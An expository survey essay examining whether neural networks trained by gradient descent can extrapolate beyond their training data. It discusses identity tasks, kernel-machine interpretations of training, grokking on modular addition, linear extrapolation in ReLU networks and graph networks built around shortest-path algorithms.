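*Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) found that wider hidden layers and better coverage of the input vectors didn't help networks recognise when two inputs were identical. Greater depth and other encodings helped somewhat, but only units built specifically to compare inputs brought generalisation close to perfect.

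### Did the designer supply the rule?

In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) replied that the identity task is surprisingly easy to solve, and gave four solutions. The first swaps the codes, so that the digit 1 is encoded as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1. The last input is then always 1 in training, so training does change its weight. They call this at best a "cheap hack". It also works only because they left out the bias, since training would otherwise split the effect between the weight and the bias, as before. The second solution turns the five digits into a single number and fits a straight line, which they admit avoids the central difficulty. The third restricts the weights to matrices that preserve the length of the input.

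The fourth solution, convolution, is more interesting because it is a standard part of image recognition. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so the weight connecting each input digit to the output digit in the same position is learned from the first four positions, where the digits vary, and also applied at the last. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared this layer with an ordinary one over 100 random starts. Both learned the even numbers perfectly. On odd numbers, the ordinary layer was right 12 per cent of the time and the convolutional layer 100 per cent.

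They then tried a task that Mitchell and Bowers took from experiments with seven-month-old infants, which involves telling three-syllable patterns like "ga ti ga" from patterns like "ga ti ti". All the test syllables were new, so the test and training examples had no active input in common. A network that used the same weights for every syllable got all the test sequences right, while the same network without sharing scored 45 per cent, about chance. Supporters and critics of neural networks had both assumed that generalisation requires overlapping features. The result shows that it doesn't, although there were only four test sequences.

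Whether this refutes Marcus depends on which claim is at issue. He had written about particular architectures, and had allowed that one that implemented operations on symbols might escape the limit. In 2020, he conceded that any number of solutions to this task could be "hacked together". Mitchell and Bowers themselves describe weight sharing and algebraic rules as two ways to implement the same symmetry. On that account, the crucial symmetry came from the designer, who decided that all positions should work alike.

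But the design did not fully determine the rule. A convolutional layer can also learn to shift every digit one place to the left, which doubles a binary number, and training on even numbers makes it learn to copy instead. The digits varied at only four positions in training, and what the layer learned there determined its output at the fifth. The first premise is therefore false as a general claim about networks trained by gradient descent, because shared weights can apply what was learned from some examples to inputs far from them. The second premise still holds, since the weight sharing came from the design, not the data.

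People bring a similar assumption to the task. Mitchell and Bowers imagine replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, different at each position, and shuffling their order in the output. A person would then find it much harder to guess how to treat a new symbol. For an ordinary fully connected network, the original task is already like this, because nothing in the network's design marks a 1 in the last position as the same symbol as a 1 in the first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the general problem of responding to a direction that never varied in training "lacks a well-defined unique solution".

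Networks can also learn part of a symmetry without being designed for it. Mitchell and colleagues took a model trained to detect whether one sentence contradicts another and reversed the contradictory pairs in the test. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so the correct answers stay the same. The model's accuracy fell from 85.9 to 78.1 per cent, while a version built to treat both orders alike scored 85.2 per cent on the reversed pairs. The ordinary model still classified most of the reversed pairs correctly, because it had partly learned the symmetry or because clues in the wording survived the reversal.

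Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) argue in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* that making a network larger doesn't give it an operation defined over variables if it lacked one. They are promoting a rival architecture and ran no comparison with language models, so this is an argument about network design, not an empirical finding. They also don't address the fact that transformers, the networks behind language models, apply the same weights to every word in a text. The explanation in terms of untrained weights therefore needs further argument before it applies to transformers.

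### Equal scores, different models

The tie between two functions is easy to see in the identity task, but in larger systems it may show up only when researchers compare several trained models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, and then gave them stress tests, which might compare accuracy across groups of patients, use images from a different camera, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Models with equal held-out scores often behaved differently on these tests. This happened in every application they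 examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

The variation between models makes this evidence of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training task itself favours the wrong solution. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, a model that uses the marks will score better on held-out images than one that ignores them, so any well-trained model should have the same fault when the marks are absent. With underspecification, a good solution would score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

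Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network five times, with different seeds, to find tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals. They measured the chance that the network ranks a random tumour image above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On held-out images from the same hospitals, the networks scored about 0.998. At another hospital, which stained its samples differently, the average was 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059 between seeds. After they converted all the images to a common stain, the average there rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001. The conversion relied only on knowledge of how dyes absorb light and used no data from the new hospital.

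This complicates the second premise. If two runs of the same method on the same data behave differently at a new hospital, part of the outcome is due to the seed, so the method's bias alone doesn't explain it. However, D'Amour and colleagues found that pushing models towards better behaviour under stress need not lower their ordinary scores. When the right function is already among the tied ones, a model can generalise better without losing accuracy on familiar inputs.

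### Language models with the same test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues make the corresponding argument about language models, which learn to predict the next word or symbol in a text, in *Position* (2024). The usual test loss averages over texts from the training distribution. A prompt that never occurs in that distribution does not affect the average, so two models can both have perfect loss yet continue the prompt differently.

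They demonstrated this with an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules define it: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding bb, which makes three of each letter. A transformer trained only on correct sentences followed the first rule in 43.7 per cent of its completions of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. The researchers then trained two more models, adding a loss term that encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they followed the first rule on these prompts.

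The ordinary training objective did not favour the rule on broken prompts, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 per cent result to inductive bias. This result is modest evidence against the third premise, since the bias here matched a sensible rule fairly often. However, their baseline was an untrained network, which scored zero, and almost any training on a's and b's might improve on that.

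Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a low loss can't guarantee in-context learning, the ability language models often have to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They start from an idealised model that has this ability and construct another whose predictions are as close to the first model's as one likes, on average over all texts, but which gives the wrong answer after a long enough prompt of examples. The construction changes the probabilities of only a few sequences, which are possible but so rare that they barely affect the average. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent would ever arrive at such a model.

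## Whether the limit lies in gradient descent itself

In the identity task, the networks' answers for odd numbers changed with the architecture and the coding of the digits, although every version was trained by gradient descent. Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that any model trained this way amounts to a kernel machine, a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. If he is right, the first premise of the sceptical argument may follow from the training method alone.

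### From the chain rule to a kernel machine

The derivation takes only a few lines. One step of gradient descent on all $N$ training examples changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The parameters affect the loss only through the network's output, so the chain rule splits each gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) = \ell'_i \,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$$

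Here $\ell'_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$. For squared error, it is twice the amount by which the output exceeds the label, so it is negative when the output is too low and zero when the output is right.

The same step changes the output at a new input $x$. If the step is small, the change is approximately $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \Delta\theta$, and substituting the first two equations gives

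$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell'_i \, K_\theta(x, x_i), \qquad K_\theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

To compute the tangent kernel $K_\theta$ for two inputs, we multiply the output's slope with respect to each parameter at one input by its slope at the other, then add up the products. In the one-parameter network $f(x) = wx$, the slope at $x$ is $x$, so $K(10, 2) = 10 \times 2 = 20$. Before training on $x = 2$ with label 6, the network's output there was 2, so $\ell' = -8$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the output at $x = 10$ should rise by $0.05 \times 8 \times 20 = 8$, and it did, from 10 to 18.

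Adding up all the steps, and letting the learning rate shrink towards zero, gives the output at the end of training:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$$

The final output is the initial output plus a contribution from every training example. An example contributes a lot if the network got it badly wrong while the kernel linked it strongly to $x$.

A kernel machine has a similar form:

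$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i K(x, x_i)$$

A kernel machine stores the training examples, measures the similarity $K$ between each of them and the new input, and adds up the similarities with learned weights $a_i$, plus a constant $b$. Domingos matches this formula to that of a network trained by gradient descent by defining a path kernel, which is the tangent kernel integrated over the whole of training. The weight $a_i$ is then the negative of the average loss derivative $\ell'_i$ over training, where moments with a larger tangent kernel count more. The network's initial output takes the place of $b$.

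He infers that a network's parameters are a "superposition of the training examples", and that applying the network to a new input compares that input with all of them at once. He uses this to explain why deep networks can fail quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example. He also doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of its data.

Real training takes finite steps on random batches, but this does little to avoid the limit. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, derived a version of the formula for finite steps, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends the formula to random batches and to optimisers such as Adam. This extension describes the output averaged over the random choices, and its proof requires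 smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

### A kernel that grows with distance

The inference from "compares with stored examples" to "works only near them" fails for a straight line. Take the model $f(x) = wx + b$, start both parameters at zero, and train it on the points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The slope of the output is $x$ with respect to $w$ and 1 with respect to $b$, so the tangent kernel is

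$$K(x, x') = x x' + 1$$

It doesn't depend on the parameters, so it stays the same throughout training. Gradient descent ends at $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, and in kernel form the trained model is

$$f(x) = 1 \cdot K(x, 1) - 1 \cdot K(x, 0) = (x + 1) - 1 = x$$

This is a kernel machine in the strict sense, with two stored examples and fixed weights of $1$ and $-1$. At $x = 1000$ the similarities are 1,001 and 1, and the output is 1,000. If the true rule is "return the input", the model is right a thousand units away from its data.

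A different kernel produces the outcome Domingos describes. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ decays with distance. Fitted to the same two points, it gives 0.55 at $x = 0.5$, which is nearly right, but 0.83 at $x = 2$ and practically zero at $x = 1000$. Domingos bases his point about brittleness on the known behaviour of kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces, where the kernels usually decay with distance. But his theorem does not require the tangent kernel to decay. He notes that this kernel reduces to a dot product for linear models, and that the peaks of a sine wave can all be close in gradient space however far apart they are on the line.

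A kernel that grows with distance doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ also lie on the curve $x^2$, and if that is the true function, the answer at $x = 1000$ should have been a million. The kernel formula is compatible with either outcome, and the model's bias towards straight lines determined its answer, as the second premise predicts.

### Weights that depend on the new input

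Most networks also resemble a kernel machine less closely than the formula suggests. In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights $a_i$ are fixed once training ends. Domingos acknowledges in a remark that his weights depend on the new input $x$, because the average that defines them uses the tangent kernel between $x$ and the training example.

Almost any function can be written in this form if the weights can vary with $x$. For a training example $x_1$ with $K(x, x_1) \neq 0$, setting $a_1(x) = (f(x) - b)/K(x, x_1)$ and all the other weights to zero makes the sum equal $f(x)$ for any $f$. The form alone therefore excludes nothing, and any conclusion about the network must depend on the particular weights that training produces.

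Courtois and colleagues find the dependence hard to interpret and prefer to stop at the integral. They point out that the rate at which the output changes at each moment of training takes the form of a kernel machine. The trained network is the accumulated result of a long series of these machines, each with its own kernel.

### A similarity that training changes

When a network's layers are extremely wide and its initial weights have a suitable scale, each parameter needs to move only a tiny amount to fit the data, so the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. Researchers call this the lazy or fixed-kernel regime. The architecture and the random initial weights determine which inputs count as similar before training begins. Training then only chooses how much weight each training example gets, so Domingos's description fits well.

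Networks of ordinary width can leave this regime. Their parameters move far enough to change the kernel, which researchers call feature learning. According to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, the best practical networks substantially outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts. The paper shows how the kernel changes in a small example, a network separating points on a circle from points in a disk inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a given point on the plane included both classes, but the 100 most similar to it by the tangent kernel increasingly belonged to the same class as training went on.

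So the network partly learns the similarity it uses at the end of training. Domingos would reply that the features are gradients of a function the designer chose in advance, and that gradient descent merely selects among them. That is true, but the selection can be the hard part. A network with a fixed architecture can compute a vast number of features, depending on its parameters, and the data determine which parameters it learns.

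The formula does imply that if the tangent kernel between a new input and every training example is zero throughout training, the output at that input never changes. This strict limit depends on whether the inputs share parameters, not on how far apart they are. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* illustrates a partial version with six ReLU units learning the line $2x + 1$ from inputs between 0 and 1.98. The test error fell steadily when every unit switched on somewhere within that range. When one unit's threshold started at 2, no training example switched it on, so its parameters never changed. The unit still switched on for test inputs above 2 and added its untrained output to the answer, and the error stayed higher. Likewise, no training example changed the weights attached to the last digit in Marcus's task.

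### Filling shapes from their boundaries

Courtois and colleagues tested Domingos's reading on tasks with a known solution. In the simplest task, a network received 64 positions, two of them marked, and had to determine whether the middle position lay between the marks. Comparing raw inputs does not help, because two inputs at the same distance from a third can have different answers. After training on 1,024 examples, the network gave the right answer for all 2,016 possible inputs. The unseen inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, so this tests whether the network learned the rule within the training distribution.

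They then trained a U-Net, a common image-processing network, on 10,000 images to fill in a closed shape given only its outline. They scored the predictions by dividing the area shared by the predicted and correct shapes by the total area the two covered. The final score was 99.80 per cent. The network also filled some unseen shapes that might confuse a person, but it scored 51 per cent on one much more convoluted shape.

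They take this as support for Domingos, because a simple algorithm would have solved every case. It sweeps each row from left to right and fills a pixel if the number of boundary pixels so far is odd. But that algorithm works less well on images than they suggest, because a horizontal stretch of outline puts several consecutive boundary pixels in the same row, and the count alternates between odd and even along them. The network did fail on the harder shape, but the rule it failed to learn was more complicated than counting boundary pixels.

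In one dimension, the counting rule is exact. Courtois and colleagues built a convolutional network suited to the rule and trained it on 10,000 sequences of 128 positions, each with exactly ten ones. With a width of eight or more, the network learned the rule. Its error was about $10^{-7}$ on 100,000 sequences with twenty ones, which lie outside the support of the training distribution.

This success depended heavily on the design. A width of two is enough to represent the rule, but at widths below eight the network never found it unless it started very close to the solution. Enlarging one of the convolutions stopped training from converging. With extra convolutions, the network reached an approximate solution, with an error of about $10^{-4}$ on sequences with four ones, $10^{-3}$ on those with ten and $10^{-2}$ on those with twenty. It was more accurate on sequences with four ones, which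 it had never seen, than on the kind it was trained on.

They conclude that a network "only learns based on similarity" and will never be guaranteed to extrapolate. The point about guarantees is fair, but Domingos's theorem is meant to apply regardless of architecture, so it can't explain why one of these networks extrapolated and another did not.

### Unseen and printed digits

The 2026 paper's image experiments add little support for Domingos, because they are weak evidence of failed extrapolation. The network trained on the digits 0 to 4 formed clean clusters for those digits in the tangent kernel, but not for 5 to 9. However, it had never seen an example of the label "7", and nothing in its task rewarded it for telling a 7 from a 9. A test with the letters M, N, U, V and A is also weak evidence. Their similarity to handwritten digits was low throughout, but a digit classifier has no right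 answer for an M, so low similarity may be the best possible outcome.

Printed digits make a better test, because the labels stay the same while the images change. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* trained a network on all ten handwritten digits and tested it on ten printed images of each. The network recognised 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 with relatively high accuracy and did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. The paper emphasises the decline outside the training domain, but the network did well on seven of the ten digits without training on any printed images. Neither result is surprising under the kernel formula, in which training affects the network's output for a printed 3 to the extent that the image shares gradients with handwritten 3s.

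### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition, or arithmetic on a clock, shows how much difference a learned kernel can make. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so $9 + 5 = 2$ when sums wrap around at 12. Suppose a network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, and trains on part of the table of sums.

For a very wide, fully connected network in the fixed-kernel regime, the similarity of two pairs of numbers depends only on how many positions hold the same number in both, because all the symbols are interchangeable at the start. If $(9, 5)$ is missing from the training data, the most similar training pairs are those like $(9, 4)$ and $(3, 5)$. None of them has the correct answer, 2, because changing one number always changes the sum. Pairs with that answer, such as $(10, 4)$ and $(8, 6)$, share no number with $(9, 5)$ and are no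 more similar to it than any other unrelated pair. The fixed kernel therefore tends to favour wrong answers.

A network that learns features can change which inputs it treats as similar. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a small transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer had learned to represent the numbers by sines and cosines, in effect placing them around circles, and to combine them with trigonometric identities. On a clock face, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The pair $(10, 4)$ also gives 420 degrees, so pairs with the same answer resemble each other in this representation.

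Networks sometimes reach such a solution long after they have memorised the training data, a delay that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It was close to perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to become as accurate on the other half. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that the delay can arise when a network first fits the data with a nearly fixed kernel and learns useful features only later.

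Grokking is good evidence that gradient descent can do more than memorise, but it is not out-of-distribution generalisation. Experimenters choose the held-out pairs at random from the same table as the training pairs, so the test is in-distribution, and every number in it normally appears in many training pairs. A harder test would leave the number 7 out of every training input. A person who had worked out the circle could place the missing symbol by elimination. But in a network that treats each number as a separate symbol, the training examples would never adjust the input weights for 7, so nothing would move it to its place on the circle.

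### Fitting networks without gradient descent

If gradient descent were responsible for how networks generalise, other ways of fitting the same data should give different results. The simplest alternative is guess-and-check, which draws the parameters at random, keeps them if the network fits the training data, and otherwise tries again. This is impractically slow for a large network, but the relative chances of ending at different settings that fit depend only on the distribution it draws from. It is equivalent to a Bayesian sampler, which starts with a probability for every function and discards the functions that contradict the data.

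Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with Bayesian sampling on images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar data. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks at a time and counted how often SGD arrived at each function. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide random networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. Among functions that fit the training data, the Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude and strongly favoured simple functions with few errors. They conclude that the architecture is the main source of this bias and that the choice of optimiser and batch size matters less.

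Their method can't show whether this agreement extends beyond the training distribution. They define a function by the labels it gives to the images in a particular test set, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same function even if they differ elsewhere. The forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* uses these findings to argue that changing the architecture usually affects generalisation far more than changing the optimiser. It also suggests, as a direction for research, that knowing exactly which kind of simplicity an architecture favours would make out-of-distribution behaviour easier to predict, but this has not yet been shown.

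Experiments with actual guess-and-check have given conflicting results, which *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in those experiments. In their own experiments, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, and greater width helped only gradient descent. All these experiments measured performance on ordinary held-out data.

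Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random guessing can generalise well in deep ReLU networks. If a small network can express the true function, a larger one can express it in an enormous number of ways, because many of its parameters make little difference. These settings take up so much of the space of possible parameters that a random choice among those that fit the data will probably be one of them. For a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ inside a large one of width $W$ and depth $D$, the probability of error after $n$ examples is at most of the order of

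$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million parameters. The error here is for new inputs from the training distribution. The theorem requires the small network to match the true function only on the support of that distribution, so it gives no guarantee anywhere else.

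### Where gradient descent does better

Alexander and colleagues are the exception, because they measured performance in directions that the training data do not cover. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network learns a table of numbers as a product of two or more other tables. Those tables were big enough for their product to be any table, and their width could grow without limit. The training data are weighted sums of the entries in the true table. Any table that fits these sums also gives the right answer for every combination of them, so the researchers tested only on sums at right angles to all the training sums.

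The data alone do not constrain those answers at all. They can be recovered because the true table has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. For example, if a two-by-two table has rank one, its first row is 1, 2 and its second row begins with 2, then the missing entry must be 4, because the second row is twice the first. A learner that favours low rank can find the missing entry, whereas one that adjusts each entry separately learns nothing about it.

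Alexander and colleagues prove that, with activations such as tanh or with no activation, guess-and-check gets worse as the factorisation gets wider, until it does no better than random parameters that ignore the training data. In a very wide factorisation, random parameters produce entries that behave almost like independent random numbers, so fitting some of the sums doesn't help predict the others. Earlier theorems had shown that gradient descent can recover the table in such cases. They also prove, under narrower assumptions, that guess-and-check improves with depth until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

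This result goes against the idea that gradient descent causes the limit. In the wide factorisation, random search among the parameters that fit gets the uncovered directions wrong, while gradient descent gets them right because it favours low rank. This extrapolation is limited, though. If the training sums are random, a new random sum would also point largely in uncovered directions, so the test is closer to an ordinary one than it may seem. The success also depends on the true table having the structure that gradient descent happens to favour.

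### Full batches and fractured representations

The randomness in SGD seems to matter less than the use of gradients. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 using the entire training set for every step. They matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD by training for longer, limiting the step size and adding a penalty that imitated an effect of small batches. Their comparison used held-out CIFAR-10 images, so the result doesn't show whether the two methods would also match on images from outside the training distribution.

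*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) criticises the internal representations that SGD produces. It compares networks that each draw a single picture by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations. Others were trained with SGD to draw the same pictures, and did so almost exactly, but their internal representations were different. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network for a skull could open or close the mouth, whereas changing one weight in the SGD network tended to distort several unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation and suggest that large models may have it too, making them worse at generalising and learning new things.

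If they are right, two networks could give the same output for every familiar input and still differ in how well they handle new ones. But they tested no new inputs in the usual sense, since each network produced only one picture. They changed the weights instead, which shows how a network is organised but not how it would respond to unfamiliar data. The networks also differed in more than the optimiser. Picbreeder's visitors arrived at the skull through a long series of other pictures, whereas SGD was given the finished skull as its target from the start. Training the SGD network on a series of simpler pictures first might have improved it as well. Gradient training also doesn't always produce a tangle, since the network trained on modular addition learned to arrange its numbers in circles without being programmed to.

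## What trained networks predict where there are no data

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that the learning method's bias determines what a network does far from its training data. For some networks, theorists can calculate this behaviour and so test, case by case, the third premise, that the bias seldom matches the task.

### Straight lines along every ray

Xu and colleagues did the calculation for infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the fixed-kernel regime. Pick a direction $v$ and move away from the origin along it, through the points $tv$ for larger and larger $t$. Their Theorem 1 is that the slope of the network's output along this ray approaches a constant $\beta_v$, which depends on the direction and the training data. For any step $h > 0$ and any tolerance $\epsilon$,

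$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \epsilon \quad \text{once } t \text{ is of the order of } \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

The slope's error thus shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$.

This follows from how a single ReLU unit behaves. With weights $w$ and bias $b$, it outputs $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. Along the ray, $w \cdot x + b$ equals $t\,(w \cdot v) + b$, which changes sign at most once as $t$ grows. After that, the unit either outputs zero or grows at a constant rate. In an infinitely wide network, however large $t$ is, some units have yet to switch because their $w \cdot v$ is very close to zero, but their share falls as $1/t$.

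Any finite ReLU network has finitely many straight pieces, so its predictions must eventually become straight. The theorem estimates how soon. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the predictions often became straight close to the edge of the data.

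Suppose a network learns $x^2$ from examples between $-1$ and 1. At $x = 1$ the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so a network that continued the tangent would follow the line $2x - 1$. It would give 5 instead of 9 at $x = 3$ and 19 instead of 100 at $x = 10$, an error of $(x-1)^2$. In practice the network's last straight piece approximates a short stretch of the curve, so it is a little flatter than the tangent. If its final bend is at 0.8, its slope is about 1.8 and it gives 4.6 at $x = 3$. More examples between $-1$ and 1 would move that prediction towards 5 but never to 9.

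Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for functions of several inputs. Their networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, but extrapolated linear functions well under a wide range of training settings. With suitable settings, the networks also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs well. This function has corners but is linear along every ray from the origin.

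Networks with other activations fail differently. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks of 64 units on $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3, and all three fitted the data almost exactly. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in straight lines, while a network with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other, but the network contained units facing both ways, so it didn't flatten on either side. At $x = 200$ and $x = -200$ it gave about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value is 40,000.

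These networks were almost indistinguishable inside the training range, so the examples can't explain why they differ outside it, as expected from the second premise. A network's bias can also match the function being learned. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, and that a two-layer network with squaring units extrapolated quadratics. A four-layer network with the same units did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

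### When a linear rule holds everywhere

A network that becomes straight along every ray could still have the wrong slopes, even if the true function is linear. Suppose the true function is $y = x$ and all the training examples have positive $x$. The functions $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ both fit the examples perfectly. The second equals $x$ everywhere, but the first is 0 for every negative input. Gradient descent never adjusts the weights of the unit $\max(0, -x)$ because no positive example activates it.

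Xu and colleagues proved that networks learn the right slopes if the training examples cover all directions. In the smallest case, the target is $g(x) = \beta \cdot x$ in $d$ dimensions, and the training set contains $d$ perpendicular inputs and their negatives. A wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network in the fixed-kernel regime then learns $g$ exactly, at every input. In two dimensions, the four examples $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ are enough.

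Their Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked inputs with random ones. If the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through, the network's output converges to $\beta \cdot x$ at every input, however distant, as the number of examples grows. A square or a thin ring centred on the origin meets this condition. A square in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive does not, because rays into the other three quadrants miss it.

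Ordinary linear regression needs much less: it can recover $\beta$ from any $d$ linearly independent inputs, because it fits only linear functions. A ReLU network can also fit nonlinear functions, so its predictions may depart from linearity in any direction without training data.

In the experiments, errors were small when the data covered all directions. They were much larger when some coordinates had only negative values in training or when one coordinate never varied. The training data in Marcus's identity task also had a coordinate that never varied, because the last digit was always 0.

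Theorem 2 is a clear exception to the first premise, because examples in a small ring determine the output a million units away. But the theorem requires a linear target, an extremely wide network and unlimited data. Real networks can do worse even when the rule is linear in their inputs, as Aguilar and colleagues found with planetary orbits.

### Building in the non-linear step

Few interesting tasks are linear, but some networks have extrapolated well on tasks that are far from linear. Many of these are graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. Each node holds a list of numbers. In each round of computation, a small ordinary network processes the numbers of each of a node's neighbours and of the edge leading to it, and the node combines the results, usually by adding them. Earlier researchers had found that such networks could compute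 shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training if each node took the minimum of the results instead of their sum.

Xu and colleagues explained this by comparing the network with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. If $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance from the start to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge from $v$ to $u$, the algorithm repeats

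$$d_k(u) = \min_{v} \big[\, d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \,\big]$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$. Suppose one neighbour is 4 kilometres from the start and 3 from $u$, and another is 2 from the start and 6 from $u$. The candidates are 7 and 8, and the node keeps 7. If the network takes the minimum by design, its small inner network has only to learn addition, which is linear. If the edges are a hundred times as long, the sums are still right, and so is the minimum.

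With a sum in place of the minimum, the inner network has to learn a non-linear function to make up for the difference. It can do this well enough on distances like those in training, but by Theorem 1 its approximation will usually turn into straight lines beyond them. As expected, both designs did fairly well in the experiments on familiar graphs, but only the one with the minimum did well on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths.

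For a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node, they proved both parts of the explanation in the fixed-kernel regime. A network that adds up its nodes can't extrapolate well on this task, but one that takes the maximum learns it exactly, provided the training graphs are varied enough. Training only on rings fails, for example, because every node in a ring has two edges.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect as changing the design. In the $n$-body problem, the network receives the masses, positions and velocities of several objects and predicts how gravity will change their velocities. The acceleration of object $u$ is

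$$a_u = C \sum_{v \neq u} \frac{m_v\,(x_v - x_u)}{\lVert x_v - x_u \rVert^3}$$

Networks given the raw quantities didn't extrapolate well to new masses or distances. Xu and colleagues then supplied the fraction in this formula for every pair of objects, and extrapolation improved. The fractions added no information, since the network could have computed them from its inputs, but they left it with a nearly linear function to learn. Supplying $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ to the network learning a sine wave helped in the same way.

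The researchers had largely written Newton's law into the inputs, and Xu and colleagues stress that finding the right non-linearity takes knowledge of the task or an extensive search. In the shortest-path task, however, the designer supplied only the minimum operation. The network learned the addition from graphs of limited size, and it held on graphs beyond that range. This matters for the second premise because the design determined what kind of function the network would extrapolate, and the examples determined which function of that kind it was.

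### Drift towards a constant

Image and text models often do something else on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that their predictions tend towards a single constant, which is often close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input at all:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i)$$

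For squared error, $c^*$ is the average training label, and for a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the frequency of each label in training. Kingfishers make up about 1 per cent of the bird app's training photographs, so if the app behaved this way, it would give "kingfisher" a probability of about 1 per cent on a photograph full of static.

They trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets, with three loss functions, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, and skin lesions from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The better the classifier did, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the constant.

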